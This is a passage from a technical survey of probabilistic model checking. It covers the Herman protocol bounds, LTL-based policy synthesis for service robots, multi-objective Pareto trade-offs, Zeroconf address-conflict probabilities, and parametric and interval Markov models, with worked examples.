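PRISM confirmed the conjecture for every odd N from 3 to 21. For N = 21, the maximum expected time was 65.33 steps with three tokens, 63.21 with five and 61.16 with seven. The formula gives 65.3333 for three evenly spaced tokens, while PRISM returned 65.3305. This shortfall is typical of an iterative method that stops slightly before converging.

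The general proof took much longer. Researchers lowered the proven upper bound from 2N² to 0.64N² and then to 0.167N². Haslegrave reached about 0.156N² in *Bounds on Herman's algorithm* (2014). Bruna, Grigore and colleagues completed the proof in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016.

Their proof extends the argument for three tokens. For K > 3 tokens, earlier work had replaced the product abc with a sum of products of three distances. The resulting value falls by (K − 1)/2 per step on average. With five tokens, this is 2 per step, so the value overestimates the time. Bruna and colleagues subtracted a multiple of a similar sum of products of five distances. The corrected value still falls by at least 1 per step on average, and they proved that it never exceeds 4N²/27. They observed that even slight variations of the correction do not work.

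The proof applies only to a fair coin. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried biased coins in PRISM, three evenly spaced tokens were not always the worst case. According to the PRISM website, a fair coin gives the lowest worst-case time for rings of up to nine processes, but a biased coin does better on the larger rings that were checked.

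## Service robots: computing policies from temporal-logic tasks and several objectives

The Bluetooth analysis checked a protocol with fixed rules, but a model checker can also compute the rules, as an optimal policy with a calculated probability of success. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift towards this use in recent years, most visibly in robotics. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) applies it to robots that check rooms and deliver objects in buildings full of people.

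### A building as a decision process

The designer draws a map whose nodes are places in the building and whose edges are direct moves between them. Each edge has an expected travel time and a probability for each place where the move may end. In one example, a robot that tries to drive from node 3 to node 4 in the morning arrives with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 it steers around people and ends up at node 0, and with probability 0.1 it gets stuck until someone helps. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded, the probability of getting stuck rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the expected travel time rises from 8.5 to 12 seconds.

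Each door adds a variable to the state, which records whether the robot has found the door open, found it closed or not yet checked it. The robot can only drive through a door that it has found open. The model grows exponentially with the number of doors, and six doors give 3⁶ = 729 combinations for every location.

The robot logs whether each move succeeded and how long it took. A separate program uses these logs to predict each move's probability of success and duration at a given time of day. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes such a program, which looks for regular patterns in irregular observations, such as when a door tends to be open. Lacerda and colleagues take these predictions as given and build an MDP for one moment. The state therefore doesn't need to include the time of day, but if a task starts just before lunch, the model uses the predictions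 for that starting time throughout.

### From a task to an automaton

Linear temporal logic, LTL, has the same operators as PCTL (X, U, F and G) but lets them nest freely, and its formulas contain no probabilities. Each formula is true or false of a whole run. The task "visit A, then B, and stay out of C until then" becomes

¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B))

The outer part requires the robot to avoid C until it reaches A, and the inner part requires it to keep avoiding C from then until it reaches B.

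A model checker translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of the run's states one by one. The current automaton state and the next label together determine the next automaton state. This task needs four:

- "A next" is the initial state. Label A leads to "B next", and label C leads to "failed".
- "B next" means that the robot has visited A. Label B leads to "done", and label C leads to "failed".
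- "Done" and "failed" are final.

With any other label, the automaton stays where it is.

This formula belongs to co-safe LTL, a fragment in which every run that satisfies a formula has a finite beginning that guarantees the formula holds, however the run continues. Lacerda and colleagues use only this fragment because they want to minimise the time until a task is finished.

### The product, and why the policy needs memory

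Suppose the robot starts in a hall, H. From there it can drive to A, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or to B, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If either drive fails, the robot ends up in C. From A or B it can always return safely to H. A shortcut from A leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4.

The product combines this MDP with the automaton. Each of its states pairs a location with an automaton state. The actions and their probabilities come from the MDP, and the label of the new location determines the new automaton state.

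| Product state | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| H, A next | drive to A | A, B next (0.9); C, failed (0.1) |
| H, A next | drive to B | B, A next (0.8); C, failed (0.2) |
| B, A next | return | H, A next (1) |
| A, B next | return | H, B next (1) |
| A, B next | shortcut | B, done (0.6); C, failed (0.4) |
| H, B next | drive to A | A, B next (0.9); C, failed (0.1) |
| H, B next | drive to B | B, done (0.8); C, failed (0.2) |

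Only six of the 16 possible pairs can occur. The robot completes the task exactly when the product reaches "B, done", so finding the best policy is an ordinary reachability problem. From "H, B next", the best action is to drive to B, with success probability 0.8. From "A, B next", returning to the hall also gives 0.8, which is better than the shortcut's 0.6. From the start, driving to A first gives the maximum, 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, while driving to B first gives only 0.8 · 0.72 = 0.576.

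The optimal policy is memoryless on the product, but the robot in the hall has to drive to A on one occasion and to B on another, so it needs memory, which the automaton state provides. A deterministic policy based only on the location succeeds with probability at most 0.54, by driving to A and taking the shortcut. Choosing at random in the hall raises this to about 0.553 at best.

### Tasks that never end

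A patrol never finishes, so whether a run succeeds depends on which automaton states recur forever. One example is the task "visit A and B infinitely often and never enter C", written GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C. Its automaton waits for A, then for B, and then enters a state called "round" before waiting for A again. If the robot enters C, the automaton moves to a state called "failed" and stays there.

Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (L, K) of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. One pair is enough for the patrol, with "failed" in L and "round" in K.

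If a run takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 each of that action's possible outcomes also occurs infinitely often. The states and actions that recur forever must therefore form an end component of the product. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from L and at least one from K. Once a run enters an accepting end component, a policy can keep it there and visit every state infinitely often, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

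To find these components, a model checker takes each pair in turn, removes the states in L along with all actions that might lead to them, and computes the maximal end components of what remains. It keeps those that contain a state from K. The usual algorithm for maximal end components finds groups of states that can all reach one another, deletes the actions that might leave a group, and repeats until nothing changes. *INTERLEAVE* (Singh, 2025) speeds this up by deleting such actions during the search for groups.

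On the map above, the patrol succeeds with probability 0. Every drive from the hall has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in C, so a robot that keeps driving will eventually enter C. The product has no accepting end component. If we add a staircase between A and B that is always safe, the pairs "A, B next" and "B, round", together with the stairs, form an accepting end component. The robot enters it if its first drive to A succeeds, so the maximum probability rises to 0.9.

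### How large the automaton can grow

If the robot has to visit n rooms in any order while avoiding one place, the automaton must record which rooms the robot has visited, which takes 2ⁿ states plus one for failure. Lacerda and colleagues measured size as states plus transitions and found that such automata grew from 15 for one room to 8,385 for six. This was still negligible compared with the size of the building model.

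Other formulas need much larger deterministic automata. For "at some point the robot is in A, and exactly 20 steps later it is in B", a deterministic automaton has to track in which of the last 20 steps the robot was in A, which takes at least 2²⁰ states, about a million. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label, needs only 22. It starts counting at one of the visits to A, and it accepts the run if, for some choice of visit, the robot is in B exactly 20 steps later. In general, translating an LTL formula into a nondeterministic automaton can cause exponential growth, and making that automaton deterministic can cause another exponential growth.

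Replacing the larger automaton with the smaller one in the product can give the wrong probability. Suppose an automaton first moves to either a "heads" or a "tails" state and accepts if the next coin toss matches. Whichever way the coin lands, one of the two choices matches, so the automaton accepts every run. In the product, however, the choice becomes an action that the policy must take before the toss. The policy is right only half the time, so the computed probability is ½ instead of 1.

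Some nondeterministic automata avoid this problem. An automaton is good for MDPs if its product with any MDP gives the correct maximum probability. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (2022) proves that such automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones with the same type of acceptance condition. Good-for-games automata meet a stricter requirement, that some rule can always make the right choice from the labels read so far.

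For Markov chains, another option is to use an unambiguous automaton, in which at most one sequence of choices accepts any given run. The different choices then correspond to events that cannot happen together, so their probabilities can be added. The coin automaton is unambiguous, and the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, the correct value. *Markov chains and unambiguous automata* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this calculation. Adding does not work for MDPs, because a policy in the product could take one action after the choice "heads" and another after "tails", although the real system can take only one.

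In *Accelerating Markov Chain Model Checking*, Li, Paul and colleagues (2025) combine good-for-games and unambiguous automata in a new method for Markov chains, which they implemented as an extension of PRISM. In *Word Automata with Limited Nondeterminism* (2026), they note that deterministic automata keep products simple but often take a lot of computation to construct.

### When a door is closed

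Lacerda and colleagues simulate an office in which a robot must visit three rooms without entering node 0, where it might block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. Every move is certain to succeed except the one from node 3 to node 4, which ends at node 0 with probability 0.2.

The optimal policy takes a detour around that risky edge and completes the task with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, the probability that all three doors are open. The expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 if the task succeeds and 14.58 if it fails. Failed runs are shorter because the robot enters fewer rooms.

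Once the robot finds a closed door, no action can complete the task, so a policy that only maximises the probability of success gives the robot no reason to continue. But it should still check the other rooms. Lacerda and colleagues therefore prioritise the probability of completing the task, then progress towards it, then the expected time. They measure progress by how much closer the automaton gets to its accepting state. Each step towards that state counts for more if fewer combinations of labels allow it. For the office task, this distance equals the number of rooms still to visit, so the second goal is to visit as many rooms as possible.

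Their algorithm runs value iteration with three numbers per state. It compares actions by probability of success, then by progress if they tie, and then by time if they tie on both. This took little longer than maximising the probability alone, except on the largest models. An alternative method, weighted skipping, lets the robot ignore parts of the task for a penalty, so the robot could go through a forbidden area to reach a room. The product must include every possible omission. With four rooms to visit, the product had a size of 17 million, and with five the program ran out of memory.

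When goals are strictly ranked, a policy cannot do worse on a higher-ranked goal to do better on a lower-ranked one. If safety ranks above travel time, the robot would take a ten-minute detour to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

### Trade-offs and the Pareto curve

The two-action example from the first section has a similar conflict. Always choosing action a succeeds with probability 6/7, about 0.857, and takes 10/7 steps on average. Action b succeeds with probability 0.8 and always takes one step. What is the highest probability of success if the average number of steps may be at most 1.2?

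No deterministic policy gets above 0.8, even with memory. A policy that starts with a has a 0.3 chance of needing a second step, so it takes at least 1.3 steps on average, which is over the limit. A deterministic policy therefore has to take b. The robot does better by choosing at random at the start. If it follows "always a" with probability 0.467 and otherwise takes b, it needs 1 + 0.467 · 3/7 = 1.2 steps on average and succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.467 · 0.057 = 0.827. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can take much longer.

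A combination of values is Pareto-optimal if no policy improves one of them without making another worse. The Pareto curve consists of all such combinations. Here it is the straight line from 1 step and 0.8 to 10/7 steps and 0.857. In general, the curve has finitely many corners. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) that deterministic policies achieve the corners and random mixtures of them achieve everything in between. If the objectives concern different targets, the policies also need one bit of memory per objective to record which targets the run has reached. For several LTL tasks, the model checker forms the product of the model with one automaton per task.

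Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues showed in 2007 how to answer such questions with a linear program. Its variables are the expected numbers of times that the policy takes each action in each state. For every state that is not final, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, plus 1 for the starting state. If A and B are these numbers for actions a and b, the program for the example is:

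maximise 0.6A + 0.8B

subject to A + B = 1 + 0.3A and A + B ≤ 1.2

The first constraint balances departures and arrivals, since a returns to the start with probability 0.3. The second limits the steps. The solution is A = 2/3 and B = 8/15, with a success probability of 0.827. Dividing A by A + B gives a policy that chooses a with probability (2/3)/1.2 = 5/9 at each step. This policy randomises repeatedly instead of once at the outset, but the averages are the same. Each further objective adds only one constraint. If the program has no solution, no policy meets all the limits.

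Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker introduced a method in 2012 that uses value iteration instead, which copes better with large models. It combines the objectives into one weighted sum and finds the best policy for that sum. In the example, suppose each step costs w units of success probability:

| Cost per step, w | Value of "always a" | Value of b | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.700 | a |
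| 0.2 | 0.571 | 0.600 | b |
| 2/15 | 0.667 | 0.667 | both |

The first two rows give the two corners. The third uses the weight at which both corners have the same value. Since no policy has a value above 2/3 at this weight, every policy with an average of 1.2 steps succeeds with probability at most 2/3 + 1.2 · 2/15 = 0.827. The mixture above reaches this limit, so the curve is complete. On larger problems, each new weight yields either a new corner or a proof that no policy achieves a point beyond the line between two known corners. The method can stop early once the gap between the known corners and the proven limits is small enough.

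*Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) computes controllers that guarantee a probability of finishing a task within a time limit and also try to achieve optional goals.

### Sampling policies instead of solving for them

Both methods need the whole model in memory, and the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of objectives. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid both problems by simulation. In lightweight strategy sampling, a 32-bit number represents an entire policy. When a simulated run reaches a state with k actions, the program hashes this number together with the state and uses the remainder after division by k to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program never has to store the policy.

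The program picks many such numbers at random and simulates the corresponding policy for each one repeatedly. For each policy, it computes a confidence interval for every objective, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with a chosen probability, 90 percent in the experiments. The least favourable ends of the intervals give combinations of values that some policy can achieve. Three variants of the method drop policies that look poor in early runs and simulate the rest afresh, because a policy may have survived the selection only by chance.

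D'Argenio and colleagues compared the method with Storm and mcsta on 40 problems. The last column below gives the factor by which the computed curve falls short of the true curve at its worst point, so 1 means no shortfall. The ranges cover different settings of the method.

| Problem | Objectives | States | Model checker | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
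| Deep-sea treasure, larger | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 3–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 6–13 s | 7.3–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 10–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Resource gathering | 2 | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | none |

The fruit tree problem has only 317 states, but with six objectives the model checker did not finish within an hour. Sampling came close to the true curve on this problem and the deep-sea problems, but was far off on others. It usually did best when it tried 3,333 policies with few runs each instead of 100 policies with many runs each.

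The guarantee is weaker than that of a model checker because it holds only with 90 percent confidence and, in any finite time, covers only one side. The method can show that some policy achieves a certain combination of values, but not that no policy does better, because it may have missed the best ones. Each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000 policies, while an MDP with two actions in each of 33 states has more deterministic memoryless policies than there are 32-bit numbers. D'Argenio and colleagues prove that a version that keeps sampling forever would eventually enclose the true curve from both sides, provided it can sample every policy, but nobody can tell when it has done so.

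D'Argenio and colleagues report that current multi-objective model checkers give inconsistent results on models in which a policy can stay in an end component forever without finishing. They therefore left such models out of their comparison.

### A correct policy for the wrong map

The largest building where Lacerda and colleagues deployed a robot was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. It covered more than 2,000 square metres, and the map had 94 nodes. Someone had to hold four doors open for the robot. The robot collected an object from a sender, took it to a receiver, brought it back if nobody accepted it, and then moved out of the way. The MDP had 10,976 states, and the product MDP had 16,672. Building the model, computing the policy and converting it into robot commands took less than seven seconds.

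The formula for this task also counts a run as successful if the sender never hands over an object, or if the robot returns the object to the sender. A high probability of satisfying the formula therefore does not imply a high probability of delivery.

Hawes and colleagues report four deployments of robots from the STRANDS project in 2014 and 2015, at a security company's offices in England and a care home in Vienna. Across these deployments, the robots operated for 104 days, drove 116 kilometres and completed 8,444 tasks. The longest run without expert help lasted 28 days. Lacerda and colleagues report that robots using their MDP model operated for more than eight months in total.

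These figures show that the software works in real buildings, but not that its probabilities are right. Lacerda and colleagues do not compare the predicted success rates and times with what the robots achieved, and the door probabilities in their office example are assumed values. In principle, a simple test would be to collect all tasks with a predicted success probability near 0.7 and count how many succeeded.

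A policy that is optimal for a wrong map can work poorly in the building. If the office doors are open with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the probability of visiting all three rooms falls from 0.729 to 0.512. The model also assumes that the doors are independent. If one caretaker unlocks them all, they are open or closed together, and the probability of visiting all three rooms is 0.9. Some failures are not on the map. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, and another run ended because a decorator switched the robot off.

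The usual reply is that the robot can plan again. Seven seconds is short enough to build a new model from the latest predictions for each task, and again when something unexpected happens. The robots also had software that detected navigation failures and tried to recover from them, for example by reversing along the path or asking people nearby for help. In the 2015 deployments, recovery succeeded in 707 of 1,700 attempts when the robot could not find a path, but in only 16 of 263 when it was stuck on a carpet.

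Replanning improves the next decision, but the original probability is still based on the old map, and no calculation covers the whole sequence of plans. Lacerda and colleagues argue that systems which only execute and replan lack the guarantees that safe deployment requires. New data may not correct every error. If the logs make an edge look worse than it is, the policy avoids that edge, and the robot collects no further data about it. On a later poster about this work, Lacerda and colleagues list uncertain models, in which the probabilities are not known exactly, as future work.

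## Address conflicts on a network: models with unknown or bounded probabilities

The service robots' maps used a fixed number for each probability. Model checkers can also handle probabilities that are unknown or known only to lie within a range. The IPv4 Zeroconf protocol is a small example. Devices on a local network use it to choose their own addresses when no server assigns them.

### The probability of a duplicate address

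A new device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and broadcasts a probe, a message to check whether the address is in use. If another device has the address, it replies, and the new device starts again with another random address. Probes and replies can get lost, so the new device sends several probes and waits after each one. If it receives no reply, it takes the address. Two devices may then share an address, which can break their existing connections.

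Bohnenkamp, van der Stok and colleagues, in *Cost-Optimization of the IPv4 Zeroconf Protocol*, model this as a Markov chain with a start state, one state per probe, and two final states for a free and a duplicate address. Let q be the probability that the chosen address is in use, p the probability that a probe for such an address goes unanswered, and n the number of probes. If the address is in use, all n probes go unanswered with probability pⁿ. Otherwise a reply sends the device back to the start. The probability x of ending with a duplicate address therefore satisfies

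x = q · (pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ) · x)

which gives

x = q pⁿ / (1 − q(1 − pⁿ))

With 1,000 devices on the network, q is 1,000/65,024, or about 0.0154. A 2002 draft of the protocol required four probes, but the final standard, *Dynamic Configuration of IPv4 Link-Local Addresses* (Cheshire, Aboba and Guttman, 2005), requires three.

| Probability that a probe goes unanswered | Duplicate address, four probes | Duplicate address, three probes |
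|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 1.6 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 · 10⁻⁵ |

With four probes, raising p by a factor of 10 raises the result by a factor of 10,000. The result therefore depends mostly on p, which varies from network to network.

It also depends on the assumption that losses are independent, which Bohnenkamp and colleagues point out is usually wrong because losses often come in bursts. Suppose the first probe goes unanswered with probability 0.01, and each later probe goes unanswered with probability 0.5 if the previous one did. All four then go unanswered with probability 0.01 · 0.5³ = 0.00125, and the probability of a duplicate address is about 2 · 10⁻⁵, which is 125,000 times the value in the table.

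More probes make a duplicate less likely but keep the user waiting longer. Under the draft, a device on a wireless network waited two seconds after each of its four probes, eight seconds in all. Bohnenkamp and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to each second of waiting, a further cost to each probe, and a large cost to a duplicate address. They then calculated what costs would make the draft's settings optimal on a poor network, where one probe in 100,000 never gets a reply and the other replies take just over a second. A duplicate address would have to cost 5 · 10²⁰, as much as waiting more than a thousand times the age of the universe. With the same costs and a much more reliable network, the best settings were two probes and a total wait of about 3.5 seconds. These results also assume that losses are independent, so they probably understate the value of extra probes.

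The chain leaves out what happens after a device takes an address. Under the final standard, devices must keep watching for conflicts while they use the address. A more detailed MDP, on PRISM's page *IPv4 Zeroconf Protocol*, includes message queues, variable delays and the rules for defending an address or giving it up. The user still has to supply a value for the probability of message loss.

### Calculating with letters instead of numbers

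A parametric model allows transition probabilities to be expressions over unknowns, called parameters, such as p, 1 − p or xy. Choosing a value for each parameter gives an ordinary Markov chain or MDP. The same parameter can appear in many places, as p does in every probe state of Zeroconf. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, mention a circuit whose gates have unknown failure rates. A designer may want to know which rates keep the circuit's failure probability below 0.3.

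State elimination computes the reachability probability as a formula. It removes the states one at a time and redirects the transitions around them. If u leads to s with probability a, and s leads to v with probability b, then removing s adds ab to the probability of moving from u to v. If s also has a self-loop with probability c, removing s adds ab/(1 − c) instead, because a run may take the loop any number of times before leaving s.

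For Zeroconf with two probes, the steps are:

1. Remove the second probe state. The first now leads to the duplicate address with probability p², and back to the start with probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p².
2. Remove the first probe state. The start now leads to the duplicate address with probability qp², to a free address with probability 1 − q, and to itself with probability q(1 − p²).
3. Remove the loop at the start by dividing by 1 − q(1 − p²). The result is qp²/(1 − q(1 − p²)), the general formula for n = 2.

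The formula gives 0/0 if q = 1 and p = 0. Every address is then taken and every probe gets a reply, so the device keeps trying forever. To avoid such cases, many methods accept only parameter values that give every transition a probability above 0.

The main difficulty is the size of the formula. A polynomial of degree 20 in ten unknowns can have more than 30 million terms, and eliminating states repeatedly multiplies and adds such polynomials. Volk and colleagues found that the formula for winning the small Orchard game, which has 90 states, was already very large. Storm can therefore also analyse parametric models without computing the formula.

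### Finding good values

Jansen and colleagues return to the die made of coin tosses, this time with two biased coins that land heads with unknown probabilities x and y. The probability of one particular face is

x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy)

For two fair coins, this is 1/6. Suppose we require this face to come up with probability at least 0.15. The feasibility problem is to decide whether any values of x and y meet this requirement, and two fair coins do.

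A program can search for such values by trying some, building the ordinary chain they give and checking it. A single success shows that such values exist. The search can also use convex optimisation, which replaces the equations near the current guess with simpler ones, solves those, and uses the solution as the next guess. If the search finds nothing, good values may still exist.

No method is likely to be fast on every model. Junges and others proved that feasibility is complete for the existential theory of the reals, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem is at least as hard as any in NP.

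The proof turns polynomials into chains. Take the question of whether some x and y between 0 and 1 satisfy y − 2x²y ≥ ½. Adding 2 to the left-hand side and dividing by 8 gives an expression with no negative coefficients:

(2/8) · x(1 − x)y + (2/8) · (1 − x)y + (2/8) · (1 − y) + (1/8) · y

A chain can have this as its probability of success. Its first step picks one of four branches with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, or fails with the remaining 1/8. The first branch has three steps that succeed with probabilities x, 1 − x and y, and the other branches follow the same pattern. The chain succeeds with probability at least 5/16 exactly when the original inequality holds. The chain has no loops and uses only simple expressions, so the problem is hard even for very simple models.

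The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. If that number is fixed, feasibility for Markov chains can be decided in polynomial time. In 2022, Jansen and colleagues described whether the same holds for parametric MDPs as an open question.

Feasibility is also useful when a model's transition probabilities are known. In a partially observable MDP, the parameters can instead be the probabilities with which a memoryless policy chooses each action, shared by all states with the same observation. Finding a good policy is then a feasibility problem. The same approach works for policies with finite memory.

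Jansen and colleagues recall that a reviewer of their first paper on the subject called it a fun problem that would probably never lead to practical advances. Early algorithms could handle only a few parameters, but the survey describes automatic analysis of models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

### Proving that a whole region is safe

When the true parameter values are uncertain, region verification checks whether a requirement holds for every combination of values in a region, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. For the two-coin die, take x between 0.1 and 0.9 and y between 3/4 and 5/6. The face then has a probability of at most 1/9, so the requirement of 0.15 fails everywhere in the box.

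Parameter lifting can often answer such questions without the formula. *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) describes its two steps:

- Relaxation gives each state its own copy of every parameter, so p in one state may differ from p in another.
- Substitution replaces each copy with a choice between its lower and its upper bound.

The result is an ordinary MDP with no unknowns, and its maximum and minimum probabilities bound those of every chain in the region. The endpoints are enough because each copy now appears in only one state. If the transition probabilities in that state are linear in the copy, increasing that copy alone can move the reachability probability in only one direction over the copy's whole range. For a parametric MDP, a second player chooses between the bounds, so the result is a stochastic game. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*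 (2019) requires the expressions to be linear in each parameter separately and the region to be a closed box.

For Zeroconf with 1,000 devices and four probes, suppose p lies between 0.01 and 0.1. In the lifted model, each probe state has a choice between these two values. The maximum probability of a duplicate address is 1.6 · 10⁻⁶, reached by choosing 0.1 every time. This one calculation proves that the probability is below 10⁻⁵ for the whole range. The maximum is also exact for the original model, because it uses the same value of p in every probe state.

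Lifting is less precise when the best value of a parameter differs between states. Suppose a run must pass two steps, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of passing both is p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. Lifting gives each state its own copy of p, so the first copy can be 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the upper bound becomes 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81.

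The usual remedy is to split the region and check each part. If the requirement is a probability of at most 0.3, it works as follows:

| Range of p | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.81 | split |
| 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.45 | split |
| 0.1 to 0.3, and 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.27 | proved |
| 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 | split |
| 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.28 | proved |
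| 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.30 | proved |

Eleven checks prove the requirement for the whole range. If the limit were exactly 0.25, no finite number of splits would be enough, because the bound for any range that contains 0.5 is slightly higher.

In general, some parts of the parameter region meet the requirement, some violate it and some remain undecided. According to Baier and colleagues, the usual aim is to decide more than 95 percent of the region, and researchers have analysed parametric MDPs with about 100,000 states and two to four parameters this way. The number of parameters matters so much because halving the range of each of 20 parameters already gives more than a million boxes.

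Better abstractions can reduce the number of splits. In the example, a tool could merge the two steps into one with probability p(1 − p) and compute that expression's range, 0.09 to 0.25. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) develops finer abstractions for the same loop of checking and splitting. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) applies lifting to models with choices and random delays. It first divides time into small steps, so both the steps and the lifting introduce error into its result.

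Monotonicity can make splitting unnecessary. If increasing a parameter never lowers the probability of failure, the worst case for that parameter is its upper bound. In Zeroconf, increasing p moves probability from "return to the start" to "go on to the next probe" in every probe state. A duplicate address is more likely from the next probe state than from the start, so each of these changes raises the probability of failure. That probability also rises with q, so a designer who knows only upper limits for p and q can check just the corner of the region where both are at their limits. In the two-coin die, the probability of the face always falls as y rises, but it is not monotonic in x, because it first rises and then falls as x rises.

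### Interval models

An interval model gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of an expression. The bounds can come from a manufacturer's tolerances, an expert's estimate or data. Bengt Jonsson and Kim Larsen introduced interval Markov chains to specify systems that were not yet complete.

The probabilities out of a state must still add up to 1, so they cannot all be at their upper bounds. Researchers commonly imagine a player called nature who chooses the probabilities. In the adversarial reading, nature works against the policy, so the result is a guarantee for every model within the bounds. The cooperative reading assumes that nature helps the policy, and gives the best result that any of those models allows.

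In the static reading of these models, nature fixes the probabilities for each state and action once, while in the dynamic reading it can choose again at every visit. Both readings give the same reachability probabilities and expected rewards when the number of steps is unlimited. With a step limit, the results can differ because nature's best choice may depend on how many steps remain.

Robust value iteration adds nature's choice to the Bellman equation. For the maximum probability against an adversarial nature, it is

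xₛ = maxₐ min Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · xₛ′

where the minimum covers all probabilities within the intervals that add up to 1. There are infinitely many of these, but a simple procedure finds the minimum. It gives each successor its lower bound and sorts the successors by their current values. It then assigns the spare probability to the successor with the lowest value until that one reaches its upper bound, then to the next lowest, and so on.

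Suppose an action has three successors with current values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Value | Interval | Adversarial choice | Cooperative choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.7, so the spare probability is 0.3. An adversarial nature gives 0.2 of it to the first successor, which then reaches its upper bound, and 0.1 to the second. The action is worth 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.61. A cooperative nature gives all the spare probability to the third successor, and the action is worth 0.79. If the state has another action that is always worth 0.65, the policy should choose that action when nature is adversarial and the first action when nature is cooperative.

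Each update takes little more computation than in an ordinary MDP. If all the lower bounds are above 0, nature cannot remove any transition, so the graph searches for probabilities 0 and 1 work as before. The usual stopping rule is no more reliable than it is for ordinary MDPs, so tools again need both lower and upper bounds. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes lower and upper values with the sorting procedure and multiplies the upper values by a factor below 1 in every round to make them converge. This can push an upper value below the true one. For example, a state that wins or loses with probability ½ each gets an upper value slightly below ½. The factor therefore has to be close enough to 1 for the error not to matter.

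### Orchard with an uncertain die

Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the Orchard die with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The maximum probability of winning fell from 0.6314 to 0.4315 with an adversarial nature and rose to 0.7961 with a cooperative one.

The lower bounds of the six faces add up to 30/36, and each face can take at most 2/36 of the spare 6/36. An adversarial nature can therefore give three faces 7/36 each and leave the others at 5/36. The raven is always among the three more likely faces. The other two are those that help the players least at that point in the game, such as the face of an empty tree.

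Under these intervals, the die can change its bias during the game, unlike a loaded die with a fixed bias, because nature chooses the probabilities separately for each state even in the static reading. To see the effect in the small version, suppose one apple and one cherry are left, the raven is one step away, and each of the four faces has a probability between 8/36 and 10/36. With a fair die, the players win with probability 0.5.

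In the interval model, the raven has probability 10/36, so the players pick a piece of fruit in this round with probability 26/36. Nature then raises the probability of the newly emptied tree's face to 10/36. The two winning faces have probability 8/36 each, so the players win from there with probability 16/26. Overall, they win with probability 26/36 · 16/26 = 0.444.

A die with a fixed bias cannot favour the apple face after the apple has gone and the cherry face after the cherry has gone. If the players know its bias, the worst such die gives the raven 10/36, the basket 8/36 and each fruit 9/36, and they win with probability 0.455. Likewise, 0.4315 is a valid lower limit for the full game with a loaded die, but it may be too pessimistic. A parametric model with one shared parameter per face would describe such a die correctly, but the calculation would be much harder.

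### Rectangularity

Robust MDPs generalise interval models by allowing any set of possible transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys these models and the algorithms behind PRISM's support for them. How hard a robust MDP is to solve depends largely on which of nature's choices are linked.

In an (s, a)-rectangular set, as in interval models, nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This lets robust value iteration solve one small problem at a time, and some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal.

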